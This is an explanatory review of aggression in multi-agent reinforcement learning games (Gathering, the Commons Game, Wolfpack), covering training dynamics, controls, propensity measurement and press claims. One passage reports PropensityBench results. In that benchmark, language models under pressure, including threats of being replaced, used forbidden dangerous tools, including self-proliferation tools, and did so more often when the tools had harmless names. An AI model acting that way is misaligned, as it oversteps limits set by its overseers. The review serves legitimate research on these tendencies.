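A high p₁ shows that an agent fires at rivals, but not that it learned to do so because removing them increases its reward. Testing this requires runs that change something about the agent, the beam or the opponent.

The simplest comparison is with an untrained agent, which shows how many shots and accidental hits occur without learning. A uniformly random agent is a better baseline than a new neural network. Without exploration, a new network picks the action with the highest estimate, and because those estimates are still arbitrary, it may fire constantly or never. Many training curves already include the random baseline, because the agents start out acting at random. In the Commons Game, agents soon tagged less than they did at the start, so they had learned to fire less, which would not be apparent from comparing their remaining shots with zero.

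Another possible control is to train agents with a beam that looks the same and takes up a step but removes nobody. Firing it only wastes time, so these agents should end up firing at a rate close to the exploration floor. If they fired as often as agents with a working beam, the usual explanation that agents fire because removing a rival leaves more apples would be wrong. Neither Leibo and colleagues nor the Commons Game study reports such a run. The shorter removal times in Gathering are a partial substitute, since a removal of zero steps would make the beam harmless. Agents did fire less when removals were shorter.

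Disabling the beam shows how tagging affects the group. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, agents without the tagging action frequently used up the apples before the episode ended. Their sustainability score, the average time at which agents collect apples, was considerably lower than in the run with the beam. Tagging had therefore protected the supply by keeping some harvesters out of the game. The peace metric can't measure the agents' tendencies in a run without the beam, because it is at its maximum whatever they have learned.

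The experiment with a single tagger is a variation on this. The tagger collected more apples than the eleven others and stayed within a smaller part of the map, where it generally kept the apples from running out. This is good evidence that the beam is valuable to an agent whose rivals don't have one, but it can't show how the same agent would use the beam against rivals that shoot back.

When both agents in a game are learning, a change in one agent's firing may be a response to the other. Fixed opponents remove this uncertainty, because if two agents face the same frozen policy from the same starting positions, differences in their behavior come from the agents themselves. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes tests of this kind. In one of its harvest games, fourteen agents under test share the map with two ready-made bots that zap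 readily and harvest too much, and a harder version has ten agents and six bots. According to the paper, the solution is to harvest sustainably and zap the bots when they come too close to a patch of apples. Frequent zapping can therefore be part of good play, so an experimenter needs to record whom an agent hits as well as how often.

A direct test for a persistent tendency is to train an agent in a game where attacking increases its reward, freeze its policy, and move it to a game where attacking does not. If the agent keeps attacking, the tendency has persisted without the incentive. If it stops, the policy depends on something it can observe in the new game. In Gathering, an agent can see whether apples are plentiful but not how long a tagged rival will stay away. Because it also has no memory, a frozen policy cannot adapt to a shorter removal time, so continued firing would be unsurprising.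 A better test in that case is to let the agent keep learning and measure how fast its firing declines.

Leibo and colleagues nearly ran the transfer test when they played matches to fill in their payoff matrices, but they report only the apples collected in those matches. Counting shots as well would have shown whether policies learned under scarcity still attacked when apples were plentiful, against opponents whose policies were frozen.

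### A formal model of propensity

These rates and controls are specific to particular games. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, propose a general mathematical model of an AI system's tendencies, which they call propensities. They object that many existing tests reduce a tendency to one average, which depends on the mix of situations in the test. The raw beam-use rate has the same weakness.

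Their starting point is a standard model of capability from educational testing:

P(success) = σ( a × (θ − b) )

Here θ is the capability of the test taker, b is the difficulty of the task, and a is the steepness of the curve. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The chance of success rises with capability and is one half when capability equals difficulty.

A propensity can be too strong as well as too weak. Each task therefore has a band, with a lower end b_l and an upper end b_u, and the test taker is likely to succeed if its propensity θ lies inside. In words, the chance of success is the chance that the propensity is high enough, times the chance that it is low enough, scaled to reach 1 in the middle of the band:

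P(success) = A × σ( a′ × (θ − b_l) ) × σ( a′ × (b_u − θ) )

If r is half the width of the band, the steepness is a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 and the scaling factor is A = 1 / σ(a′ × r)². The adjustment makes the sides steeper for narrow bands, which keeps the chance of success near one half at each end. As the upper limit goes to infinity, the formula reduces to the capability curve.

Suppose someone had built a scale of aggression and applied it to the Melting Pot harvest game, where an agent does badly if it never zaps the destructive bots or if it zaps everyone. Let the band run from −1 to 1, and let a be 1. Then r is 1, a′ is about 2.72 and A is about 1.14. An agent at 0 always succeeds, while an agent at 1 succeeds 57 per cent of the time and an agent at 2 succeeds 7 per cent of the time. An agent at −2 also succeeds 7 per cent of the time, because it lets the bots strip the patches.

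To measure θ, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give a system many tasks with known bands and find the value of θ that makes its pattern of successes and failures most likely. They tested twelve language models, including GPT-4o and o1, on four traits other than aggression: preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions on things one does not know). Each trait had about 250 multiple-choice questions, written to be easy so that lack of ability would not affect the answers.

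The researchers also instructed the models to show each trait at seven levels, from −3 to +3. For most combinations of model and trait, the measured propensity had a correlation of 0.9 or more with the instructed level. The exceptions included one model with a correlation of only 0.12 for introversion. These results indicate that the method can detect a tendency created by a prompt, but they are weaker evidence that it would detect one acquired through long training in a game. The researchers leave long tasks and social settings to future work.

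They then tested whether propensities help predict which questions a model will answer correctly. They measured the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is guessing. On a set of questions, half of which had no answer in the accompanying text, classifiers given only the capabilities each question demanded averaged 0.67 to 0.69. Adding the demands on ultracrepidarianism raised the averages to between 0.69 and 0.70. On six benchmarks not designed around a propensity, the average gain was 0.019 when the classifier had not seen the benchmark before and practically nothing when it had. These gains are modest, but they suggest that propensities carry some information that capabilities lack.

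Before applying the model to aggression, researchers would have to decide what counts as success. In Gathering, attacking a peaceful rival can increase an agent's own harvest while reducing the total for both. The best band for the attacker then differs from the best band for the pair, so the same shots would count as success if the goal is the attacker's harvest and as failure if the goal is the combined harvest.

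Romero, Li and colleagues (October 2026) extended the approach to 28 traits with 8,376 test items in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*. None of the traits is called aggression, and the nearest ones are not good substitutes. They define competitiveness as a preference for relative advantage, but a Gathering agent gains nothing from being ahead of its rival and may attack only to get the apples. Low cooperativeness means refusing to work with others or share resources, so an agent that picks apples and ignores everyone else could score as uncooperative without harming anyone. Agreeableness and psychopathy come from human personality research and cover much more than attacks.

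Romero and colleagues checked whether one language model, reading the finished items, would assign the same bands as the model that had written them. They did not measure any AI system with the battery. Both ends of the band matched exactly for 30.5 per cent of the items and were within one level for 83.2 per cent. Psychopathy had the lowest exact agreement, at 6.2 per cent, compared with 62.1 per cent for cooperativeness. As they point out, this is only agreement between two language models using the same written criteria. A scale for aggression would also need evidence from behaviour, for instance that agents with higher scores have a higher p₁ in a game with a beam.

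### Benchmarks of harmful choices

Other tests count harmful choices instead of using a scale. MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan and colleagues published in 2023, consists of 134 text-based games in which an agent pursues goals by choosing from a menu of actions. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) lists the benchmark's measures of harm as power-seeking, disutility and thirteen kinds of ethical violation. Physical harm, killing and stealing are separate categories, so one could count only those that match aggression as the term is used here and exclude others such as deception or spying.

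According to the survey *AI Deception* (2023), agents trained by reinforcement learning without ethical restrictions were the best at reaching their goals in these games and behaved unethically most often. An online critique, *We observe some tension between maximizing reward and behaving ethically*, points out that the trained agent had played a game around 8,000 times, and questions whether it is surprising that it beat a random agent or a language model with no practice. The critique is about points scored, but experience could also affect the harm counts. An agent that gets further into a story may reach more scenes in which it can kill or steal. A fair comparison with a random agent would divide each agent's harmful choices by the number of scenes in which it could make one, just as p₁ divides shots by opportunities.

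*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gives language models harmful tools and tests whether they use them. Each scenario sets a task and provides two tools, both described as able to complete it. One is safe, and the other is dangerous and explicitly forbidden. The tools only simulate their effects, and the forbidden one needs no input, so a model can use it without any special skill. This removes differences in capability from the measurement.

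The safe tool is rigged to fail. Each correct call returns an error, which the system blames on a fault elsewhere. The model then receives up to twelve messages of increasing pressure, such as a nearer deadline or a threat to replace it, and has up to twelve turns at each level. The score is the share of scenarios in which it uses the forbidden tool at least once:

PropensityScore = scenarios with any use of the forbidden tool / all scenarios

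Sehwag and colleagues measure how often models use a forbidden tool, averaged over scenarios in cybersecurity, biological weapons, chemical weapons and self-proliferation (a system's attempts to copy or preserve itself). Before any pressure, OpenAI's o3 used the forbidden tool in about 2.2 per cent of scenarios and the small model Qwen 3 8B in about 57.8 per cent. By the end of the pressure sequence, the average across all models was 46.9 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79.0 per cent.

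Part of the increase could come from repetition. A model under full pressure goes through up to 13 levels, including one without pressure, and using the forbidden tool at any one of them counts as misuse. If a model had a 2.2 per cent chance of using the tool at each level, regardless of the messages, its final score would be about 25 per cent. A run of equal length with neutral messages would show how much the pressure adds. Sehwag and colleagues report that misuse often begins as soon as the pressure does, which suggests that repetition doesn't explain the whole increase.

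The names of the tools also affect the score. When the researchers gave the forbidden tools harmless-sounding names but kept their functions and the warnings about them, the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8 to 59.3 per cent. Such a score therefore measures how a model responds to a particular presentation of the choice, and models can be compared fairly only if the wording is the same.

A Gathering agent that never fires can still collect apples, but a model in *PropensityBench* that avoids the forbidden tool cannot finish its task. The score therefore measures how often models choose harm over failure, and it probably overstates how often they would choose harm if the safe tool worked. Only 30 of the 979 scenarios are in "Dominating Other Agents", the category closest to attacks on other agents, so the overall score provides little evidence about aggression.

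## How the tendency changes during training

A firing rate describes an agent at one point in its training. The rate can fall and later rise again even if the rules of the game stay the same. An attack in these games earns no immediate reward, so an agent has to learn its value from what happens afterwards. That depends on how many apples are left, which depends on how well all the agents have learned to pick them.

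### How a shot acquires value

An untrained agent fires at random, on about one step in eight, and some of these shots hit a rival. The shooter gets no points for a hit, but a few steps later it may find an apple that the rival would otherwise have taken. Each Q-learning update covers only one step, so the apple's value has to pass back through the steps in between before it affects the estimated value of the shot.

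Take an invented case in which an agent is three steps from an apple and a rival is closer to it. If the agent tags the rival, it gets the apple on its third step after the shot. If it doesn't, the rival gets the apple. Suppose that all estimates start at zero, that the discount factor is 0.99, and that each update closes the whole gap (α = 1). As the agent repeats the sequence, its estimates develop like this:

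| Run | Shot | First step | Second step | Third step (picks the apple) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1 |

The shot first gains value on the fourth run. On the fifth, the value would reach the turn that brought the rival into line, so this agent learns to fire at a rival in front of it before it learns to seek one out. Real learning rates are much smaller and the process takes many more repetitions, although agents store past steps and can learn from one lucky shot many times. In Gathering, the chain has an extra link because it takes two hits to remove a rival.

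With a discount factor of 0.9, the shot in this example would be worth 0.73 instead of 0.97. Leibo and colleagues found that Gathering agents with a higher discount factor attacked more. They suggest this is probably because tagging brings only a delayed reward. Even these agents did not learn to attack when apples were very abundant.

The same updates can teach an agent to stop firing. Suppose it collects half an apple per step whether or not a rival is present. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted value of its future harvest is 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50 apples. A shot postpones all of this by one step, so the estimate for firing settles at 0.99 × 50 = 49.5. The difference is only 1 per cent, but a Q-learning agent takes the action with the highest estimate, so it stops firing deliberately once it has learned the difference reliably.

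After that, the agent fires only when exploration makes it act at random. At the end of the usual schedule, this happens on about 1.25 per cent of steps. These random shots are its only new evidence about the beam. If apples later become scarce, a random shot has to hit another player before the agent can learn that tagging now increases its reward.

### Three phases in the Commons Game

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* followed agents through several thousand episodes in which this kind of reversal took place. Twelve agents share a large open map, each learning independently with the same method and the same small network as in Gathering. One hit removes a rival for 25 steps, and neither agent gains or loses points by it. Apples have no fixed regrowth time. The chance that an empty spot produces a new apple depends on how many apples remain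 within two squares of it:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Never |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| More than 4 | 10% | 10 steps |

Thinning out a patch can therefore slow its regrowth tenfold, and taking the last apple stops regrowth until the map resets at the end of the episode. A selfish agent can learn to avoid depleting patches when it is alone. On a small map where a single random player sometimes ate everything, a trained agent harvested sustainably and came close to the best possible route. In a group, however, if an agent leaves an apple, another agent will probably eat it.

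During the first 900 or so episodes, which the researchers call naïvety, apples stayed plentiful. The agents moved at random at first and gradually learned to head for denser patches. Tagging brought them no benefit and they soon learned not to do it, so the peace metric, the average number of agents in play, rose steadily. Part of this rise may be due to the training schedule, which reduced random actions from 100 per cent to 10 per cent and so made accidental tags less common. The total harvest was already close to its highest level in training.

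The agents then became so good at picking apples that, from about episode 900, they stripped the map in every episode. The researchers call this phase "tragedy". In a recording made after 1,100 episodes, the apples were gone about halfway through. At the low point, the group collected less than half as many apples as when all the agents acted at random.

Recovery began around episode 1,500, in the phase called maturity. Agents discovered that when apples were very scarce, tagging a rival left them the apples the rival would have taken. They then began tagging rivals when apples were less and less scarce. Peace declined steadily, while the harvest and its sustainability recovered and eventually rose slightly above their original levels.

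The spread of aggression from scarce to abundant situations may be another case of value propagating back to earlier states. Once agents have learned that a rival's absence is valuable on a nearly bare patch, further updates assign part of that value to earlier steps, when the patch was still full. A network also tends to give similar estimates for similar images, which could help aggression spread.

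### Why the harvest grew as peace declined

A tagged agent cannot pick apples, so frequent tagging leaves fewer harvesters on the map at any time. The Commons Game study explains the recovery this way. An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a map has 100 places for apples, and apples regrow in 10 per cent of the empty places each step as long as at least half of all places hold an apple. The map can then supply at most 50 × 0.1 = 5 apples per step. Twelve agents that each pick one apple every two steps take 6, so the stock shrinks. Once 80 places are empty and most of them have only one or two apples nearby, the regrowth rate falls to about 1 per cent, and the twelve agents share about 80 × 0.01 = 0.8 new apples per step.

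Eight agents together take 4 apples per step, which the map can supply indefinitely. Keeping an average of four of the twelve agents out of play during a 1,000-step episode requires 160 tags, since each tag removes an agent for 25 steps. Agents also collect fewer apples while they are chasing and aiming, which helps protect the stock.

Each shooter gains apples for itself, and the healthier apple stock is a side effect that benefits every agent still in play. This can happen even if no agent values conservation.

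Groups trained without the beam often ran out of apples, so in this game a higher peace score went with a worse outcome. But disabling the beam both keeps all twelve agents on the map and stops them from driving others away from a particular patch. One could test the first effect alone by removing agents at random, as often as tags had removed them, without giving anyone a beam, but the study does not include such a run.

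Some later evidence supports the explanation that fewer harvesters are better. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) trained groups of different sizes in Commons Harvest, a later version of the game, and a single agent performed best. In principle, a group should be able to match or exceed that performance. But an agent gets the full reward for each apple it picks, while the slower regrowth that follows affects the whole group, and this incentive is enough to lead agents to pick too much.

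### Territories and walls

A lone agent has the whole map to itself, and an agent that shares the map can use its beam to keep part of it to itself. The researchers tested this by giving a beam to only one of twelve agents. That agent guarded its own territory and generally kept it stocked with apples, while the other eleven had most of the map and stripped it of apples.

The tagger holds back out of the same self-interest that led agents to ruin the shared part of the map. An agent with a region to itself suffers all the harm from overpicking there, and it later collects the apples it has spared. But the tagger needed an advantage to keep a region to itself, and the experiment deliberately gave it the power to exclude others. The result is therefore evidence of how an agent uses that power, but it doesn't show how often territories arise among equals.

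In the next experiment, all twelve agents had the beam. Three maps had apples in the same places but different internal walls. The first was divided into four regions with a single entrance each, the second had two additional entrances to each region, and the third had no internal walls. A fourth map kept the single entrances but packed the apples more densely in one corner, so they grew back faster there. The researchers measured equality with a score based on the Gini coefficient. The score is 1 when all agents collect the same amount and about 0.08 when one agent collects everything. Harvests were more unequal on the maps where a region was easier to guard.

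The researchers then took the agent that had collected most in the first 1,000 episodes and checked whether it stayed ahead for the rest of training. Where all regions were equally rich and had one entrance, its lead eventually disappeared. On the map with one richer corner, the others never caught up. On the maps with extra entrances or no walls, early success brought no lasting advantage. Picking the best of twelve agents after the fact favours a lucky one, but the researchers did this on all four maps, so luck alone would not explain the difference between them.

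The paper attributes the leading agent's advantage to its being the first to learn how to exclude others, but it identifies that agent by its harvest rather than its shots. On the open map, agents had learned not to use the beam by episode 900, and tagging returned only after about episode 1,500. Walls may therefore make exclusion worthwhile much earlier, or the agent may have led for another reason, such as finding the rich corner first. Counting each agent's shots at the entrances would show which explanation is right.

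### What a tagger gains from its neighbours

Whether tagging benefits an agent also depends on how many others tag. A Schelling diagram, devised by the economist Thomas Schelling for choices like this, plots the average payoff of each of two options against the number of players who have chosen one of them. In the Commons Game study, the options are a policy that tags and a policy that does not. The researchers had mixed groups of the two play and recorded what each type collected.

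After 3,000 episodes of training, taggers collected more than non-taggers however many of the twelve agents were taggers. A player choosing between the two policies would therefore always choose to tag, and the only Nash equilibrium, a combination in which nobody gains by switching alone, is for all twelve to tag. But the group collected the most in total with five taggers and seven non-taggers.

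The diagrams also show how one agent's choice affects the others. After 500 episodes, replacing a tagger with a non-tagger lowered everyone's returns. After 3,000 episodes, when there were more than five non-taggers, the same replacement helped the remaining taggers and hurt the other non-taggers, probably because the taggers had one fewer armed competitor while the non-taggers had to share what was left with one more harvester. Agents were giving up the beam around episode 500 even though extra taggers were good for the group at that stage. An independent learner isn't rewarded for the benefit its shots bring to others, so that benefit cannot affect what it learns.

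In the study's appendix, the non-taggers are players that cannot tag, so the diagrams compare agents that have a beam and have learned to use it with agents that have none. The diagrams are good evidence that the beam is worth having, but they do not show how often an agent should fire it. An agent that fired only at intruders on its patch might do better than either type.

Guo and colleagues drew Schelling diagrams for their own harvest games but divided the agents differently. They trained cooperators on a reward shared by the whole group and defectors on individual rewards, so the main difference was how greedily the agents picked apples. On an open map, a single defector could severely cut the others' returns by taking the last apple of a patch. On a map with two enclosed rooms, this required more than one defector, because a lone defector that had emptied one room still had to find the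 entrance to the other.

### Why Gathering took a different course

Agents in the Commons Game first stopped tagging and later resumed. In Gathering, Leibo and colleagues found that differences in beam use between settings emerged quite early in training and mostly persisted. When the rate of beam use changed with learning, it almost always rose.

The contrast may be smaller than it looks. A random agent fires on 12.5 per cent of its steps, so a Gathering agent that ended up peaceful must have fired less than it did at the start, unless the measurements leave exploration out. The remark about rising beam use probably refers to training after that initial random period. The Gathering study also tracks shots, while the Commons Game study tracks absences. Even so, nothing in Gathering corresponds to the later part of training in the Commons Game, when agents that had long stopped attacking began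 again.

The number of agents could explain part of the difference. In a two-player game, removing the rival leaves all its apples to the attacker, whose harvest can double. If twelve agents share the apples equally and one is removed, the attacker's harvest grows by only one eleventh because the other ten also benefit. By the earlier calculation for scarce apples, an attacker in Gathering can spend up to 25 steps aiming for a 25-step removal without losing apples overall, but an attacker in a group of twelve can spend only about two. The Commons Game beam partly offsets this because it is five squares wide and needs only one hit. A rival on the same patch also reduces an agent's harvest far more than one at the other end of the map, so tagging a nearby rival can still increase the attacker's harvest.

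The initial supply of apples may also explain why aggression develops differently in the two games. Every Commons Game episode starts with a full map, and untrained agents don't empty it, so they gain nothing by shooting each other and learn not to. In the harsher versions of Gathering, apples are scarce from the start of training, so even an untrained agent can gain by removing its rival.

The games also produce scarcity in different ways. In Gathering, the designers set it through the apples' regrowth time, which doesn't depend on how many apples the agents pick. In the Commons Game, the agents create scarcity themselves, but only once they have become skilled harvesters, so the value of an attack changes as their skill grows. This seems to be the best explanation for why tagging returned after 1,500 episodes, since neither the group's size nor the map's state at the start of each episode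 changed during training.

Neither study varied these factors one at a time. One could run Gathering with twelve agents, the Commons Game with two, or the Commons Game with apples that regrow on a fixed timer, and record shots per opportunity throughout. Starting Commons Game episodes with almost no apples would test the effect of initial abundance. If that abundance teaches agents not to use the beam, agents trained without it should tag from early on.

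### Training curves from newer versions

Several groups have since rebuilt the game. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work and describe the three phases as typical of learning in the game, but some newer agents show no sign of the third phase.

The agents in Guo and colleagues' experiments seem to have depleted the apples without a later recovery. Seven agents were each trained on their own reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, in small steps, instead of always choosing the action with the highest estimate. They had a return of 67 on the open map, compared with 420 when they shared one reward, and left fewer than two apples on the map in each of the three harvest games. Apples are harder to preserve in this version because they grow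 back more slowly, with a chance of at most 2.5 per cent per step instead of 10. Guo and colleagues do not report how often the agents fired, so the agents may have stopped using the beam, or they may have fought constantly without protecting the apples.

If the PPO agents did stop firing, a lack of exploration might have kept them from starting again. The Q-learning agents of 2017 acted at random on a tenth of their steps throughout training, so they still fired occasionally during the tragedy. A PPO agent draws its actions from its own policy. If it learns while apples are plentiful that firing wastes time, it may later fire too rarely to find out that this is no longer true. A simple test would be to force PPO agents to fire at random on about 1 per cent of steps.

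*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) describes only two phases of training for its two comparison methods in a harvest game. Their collective reward first rose steeply to a peak, and at the end of training the agents still left hardly any apples on the map. Here too, the published curves show rewards rather than attacks.

Fighting can also break out late in training without any recovery of the harvest. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) reports on agents with a social preference in their reward, trained in Commons Harvest for 14 million frames, twice the usual length. Most of them barely changed after the first 7 million, but one type, in a setting that encouraged less varied actions, "collapses into beam fights". This case counts somewhat against the explanation that too little exploration keeps agents from firing again, because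 less variety would then be expected to make a return to firing rarer. However, these agents have a different reward from the selfish ones. Unlike in the 2017 result, the conflict did not rescue the harvest. Tagging helps the group only if it removes enough harvesters to let the apples recover and still leaves the others time to pick them.

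## Whether more capable learners attack more

Agents that train in the same game can fire at different rates because they learn differently. Leibo and colleagues tested this in a third experiment by varying three properties of the agents in Gathering: the number of units in the neural network, the discount factor, and the number of past steps stored for the agent to learn from. They varied the same properties in a second game, Wolfpack, where two agents can hunt together or alone.

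| Property increased | Beam use in Gathering | Hunting alone in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Network size | More | Less |
| Discount factor | More, except where apples were very abundant | More |
| Store of past steps | Less | Less |

The result for network size attracted the most attention, partly because Leibo and colleagues suggest reading network size as the agents' "cognitive capacity". They compared two sizes, but in the text of the paper they state neither the sizes nor the number of training runs behind each curve. They give only the default, two hidden layers with 32 units each. The agent's view is 16 by 21 squares in three colour channels, so a fully connected network of that size has about 33,600 parameters. The two stores of past experience held 100,000 and a million steps, roughly the last 100 and the last 1,000 episodes. The only discount factor given in the text is the default,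 0.99.

Without the number of runs, it is hard to judge how much of the gap between two curves could be due to chance. But in DeepMind's own account, Leibo and colleagues report that larger networks tagged more at every level of apple scarcity they tested.

### Two wolves and one prey

In Wolfpack, two wolf agents chase a prey agent. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance of the prey receives a reward, and each receives more if both are that close. The rationale is that a lone wolf may lose the carcass to scavengers, while two can protect it.

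Leibo and colleagues measured defection as two minus the average number of wolves near each capture. If a pair makes 100 captures and both wolves are close by for 70 of them, the average is 1.7 and the score is 0.3, which is also the share of lone captures. The score fell when the researchers raised the reward for a joint capture or widened the distance that counted as close. Widening the distance may have lowered the score partly without any learning, since a wolf is more likely to be inside a larger circle by chance.

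The wolves learned to cooperate in two ways. Either they met first and then hunted as a pair, or one found the prey and waited beside it until the other arrived. Wolves with larger networks made fewer lone captures than those with smaller ones, the opposite of what one might expect from Gathering alone.

Wolfpack has no beam, so a wolf cannot remove or rob its partner, and hunting alone is a failure to coordinate rather than an attack. *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning* (2020), however, reused Wolfpack to study teamwork and also trained the prey, with a penalty of one point for each capture. Wolves that coordinate well are more dangerous to such prey. The Wolfpack result is good evidence that larger networks cooperated better with a partner, but it does not show that they were less aggressive towards everyone.

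### The harder strategy needs the larger network

Leibo and colleagues explain both results by how hard each strategy is to carry out. In Gathering, an agent can pick apples while mostly ignoring its rival, but to tag the rival it has to turn towards a moving target and hit it twice. In Wolfpack, a wolf can chase the prey without knowing where its partner is, but for a joint capture both wolves have to be in the right place at the right time. A small network can learn the easy strategy in each game but has more trouble with the hard one, which is attacking in Gathering and cooperating in Wolfpack.

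Both games can be Prisoner's Dilemmas when reduced to a table of four payoffs, although some settings of Wolfpack give Chicken or a Stag Hunt instead. Two games with the same kind of payoff table can therefore respond in opposite ways to a larger network, so the payoffs alone are not enough to predict its effect.

Which strategy is harder depends on the game, and even in Gathering the answer isn't clear. Leibo and colleagues point out that the most efficient peaceful policy may also need coordination, so that both agents don't head for the same apple. In a world with narrow corridors, an agent might cooperate by standing aside to let another through, or defect by blocking its way. A larger network could help an agent learn either behavior.

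The difficulty of aiming could plausibly explain why small and large networks fire at different rates, but the experiment does not isolate its effect. Leibo and colleagues plot how often agents fired, not how many shots hit, so the curves don't show whether larger networks aimed better. A simple test would be to widen the beam until aiming takes almost no skill. If difficulty explains the difference in firing rates, most of that difference should disappear.

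### What foresight and aim are worth

The calculation for a single attack can show how foresight affects the decision to fire. In the scarce case (a supply of 0.2 apples per step, ten steps of aiming and 25 steps of absence), the attack gained 1.5 apples when later apples counted as much as immediate ones. An agent that shares the map collects 0.1 apples per step. If it attacks, it loses this for ten steps and then collects an extra 0.1 per step for 25. With discounting, the gain becomes

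0.1 × [ (γ¹⁰ + γ¹¹ + … + γ³⁴) − (1 + γ + … + γ⁹) ]

With γ at 0.99, the 25 later steps together count as 20.09 immediate ones and the ten aiming steps as 9.56, so the attack is worth about +1.05 apples. With γ at 0.9, the later steps count as only 3.24 and the aiming steps as 6.51, so the attack is worth about −0.33. The two agents have the same beam, aim and rival, but only the first has a reason to fire. Longer foresight alone can therefore lead an agent to use an option it would otherwise leave unused. In this example, attacking becomes worthwhile when γ rises above about 0.945.

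The agent with γ at 0.9 would not gain even if a tag removed its rival for good. All the extra apples it could ever collect would count as 3.49 steps' worth, still far less than the 6.51 it gives up by aiming. A quicker shot would help it more than a longer removal, as the same calculation shows for other aiming times:

| Steps spent aiming | Gain without discounting | Gain at γ = 0.99 | Gain at γ = 0.9 |
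|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +2.0 | +1.62 | +0.14 |
| 10 | +1.5 | +1.05 | −0.33 |
| 20 | +0.5 | about 0 | −0.77 |

These invented numbers also fit the explanation for network size. An agent that needs 20 steps to line up a shot gains almost nothing from attacking at the default discount factor, and might well learn not to fire the beam. If a larger network lets it line up the shot in five steps, attacking becomes clearly worthwhile, even though the rules and rewards haven't changed.

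When apples are plentiful, attacking doesn't benefit an agent, however much it values future rewards. At a supply of one apple per step, the agent in the example loses about 4.8 apples by attacking if its discount factor is 0.99, and 3.3 if it is 0.9. This fits the finding that even agents with high discount factors did not learn to attack where apples were very abundant.

A higher discount factor may not make an agent more capable. The designer chooses it, and it determines how future rewards are weighted in the sum the agent tries to maximise. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 that never fires may already be maximising that sum.

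### Where patience favours cooperation

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, foresight usually works the other way. Take the payoffs from the earlier table, and suppose each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for ever. A player that defects gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, while a player that keeps cooperating gets 3 every time. Cooperation pays if

3 / (1 − γ) ≥ 4 + γ / (1 − γ)

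which holds when γ is at least one third. The threshold depends on the payoffs. If defecting against a cooperator paid 5 instead of 4, it would be one half.

In experiments, Q-learning agents in such games also cooperated more when they gave future rewards more weight. In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (2026), which places agents on a grid, lowering this weight, called the discount factor, reduced cooperation and nearly eliminated it at 0.7 or below. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes a study in which clusters of cooperators grew as the discount factor rose, until every agent cooperated.

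The difference comes from the timing of gains and losses. Defecting in the repeated game brings an immediate gain and later punishment, which deters a patient player more. Firing in Gathering means collecting fewer apples at first and more later. The agents in Gathering also have no memory, so a victim cannot remember who hit it and retaliate or hold back accordingly. If they could, a patient agent would have to weigh the later punishment against the later apples, and the effect of a higher discount factor might shrink or reverse.

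In Wolfpack, a higher discount factor led to more lone hunting, and timing does not explain this. If a wolf has reached the prey, the prey stays where it is, and a joint capture pays the wolf twice as much as a lone one, then waiting w steps for the partner is worthwhile when 2 × γʷ is more than 1, where γ is the discount factor. That allows a wait of up to 68 steps at 0.99 but only six at 0.9, so patient wolves should cooperate more. This calculation leaves out the later hunts that a wait postpones, but with them included, the patient wolf still has more reason to wait.

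Leibo and colleagues explain the discount factor's effect in Gathering but not in Wolfpack. A patient agent may have a harder learning problem because its estimates depend on events much further ahead. It might then settle for the easier strategy even though the harder one would suit it better. If so, the discount factor, which is meant to represent foresight, also affects how well an agent learns, and its effect in Gathering may come from both.

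### When experience helps the target

Agents with a larger store of past steps use the beam less, which Leibo and colleagues attribute to better dodging. They suggest that in Wolfpack the extra experience helps the wolves coordinate, so they hunt alone less often.

The aiming time in the calculation depends on both agents. If the target learns to step out of the line of fire, the attacker needs longer to land the same two hits. At the default discount factor, increasing the aiming time from ten steps to 20 reduces the gain from 1.05 apples to almost nothing. The attacker may then learn to fire less, even if its aim is as good as before. A game can therefore become more peaceful as both agents improve, provided evasion improves faster than aim.

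A larger store, however, keeps each step for longer rather than giving the agent more practice. The agent therefore continues to learn from steps recorded when its rival behaved differently, and may adapt slowly to what the rival does now. This could also reduce firing for reasons unrelated to dodging, for instance if the agent keeps learning from a period when its shots rarely hit.

Hit rates would help separate the two explanations. If better evasion is the cause, the share of shots that hit should fall as the store grows. One could also give the larger store to only one of the two agents. If evasion is the cause, the other agent should then fire less, because it faces a target that dodges well.

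### The claim that intelligence breeds aggression

Much of the press coverage linked larger networks to intelligence, and intelligence to aggression. Quartz wrote that a more intelligent network is quicker to become aggressive where aggression pays, and saw questions about whether intelligence and aggression are linked. Fortune (2017) was calmer, but it too introduced the finding with the words "more concerning still". ScienceAlert made the strongest claim, that aggression "set in" only when the researchers tested more and more complex agents.

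ScienceAlert's version is wrong. In the scarcity experiment, agents with the tiny default networks learned to attack when apples were rare. The network-size experiment compared only two sizes and found a difference in how much agents fired, not a level of complexity at which firing began. Quartz's wording is closer because it limits the claim to situations where aggression is advantageous, and the article also reports the opposite result in Wolfpack. Business Standard called the Gathering result chilling but correctly explained that zapping was the harder behaviour in Gathering, while cooperating was harder in Wolfpack.

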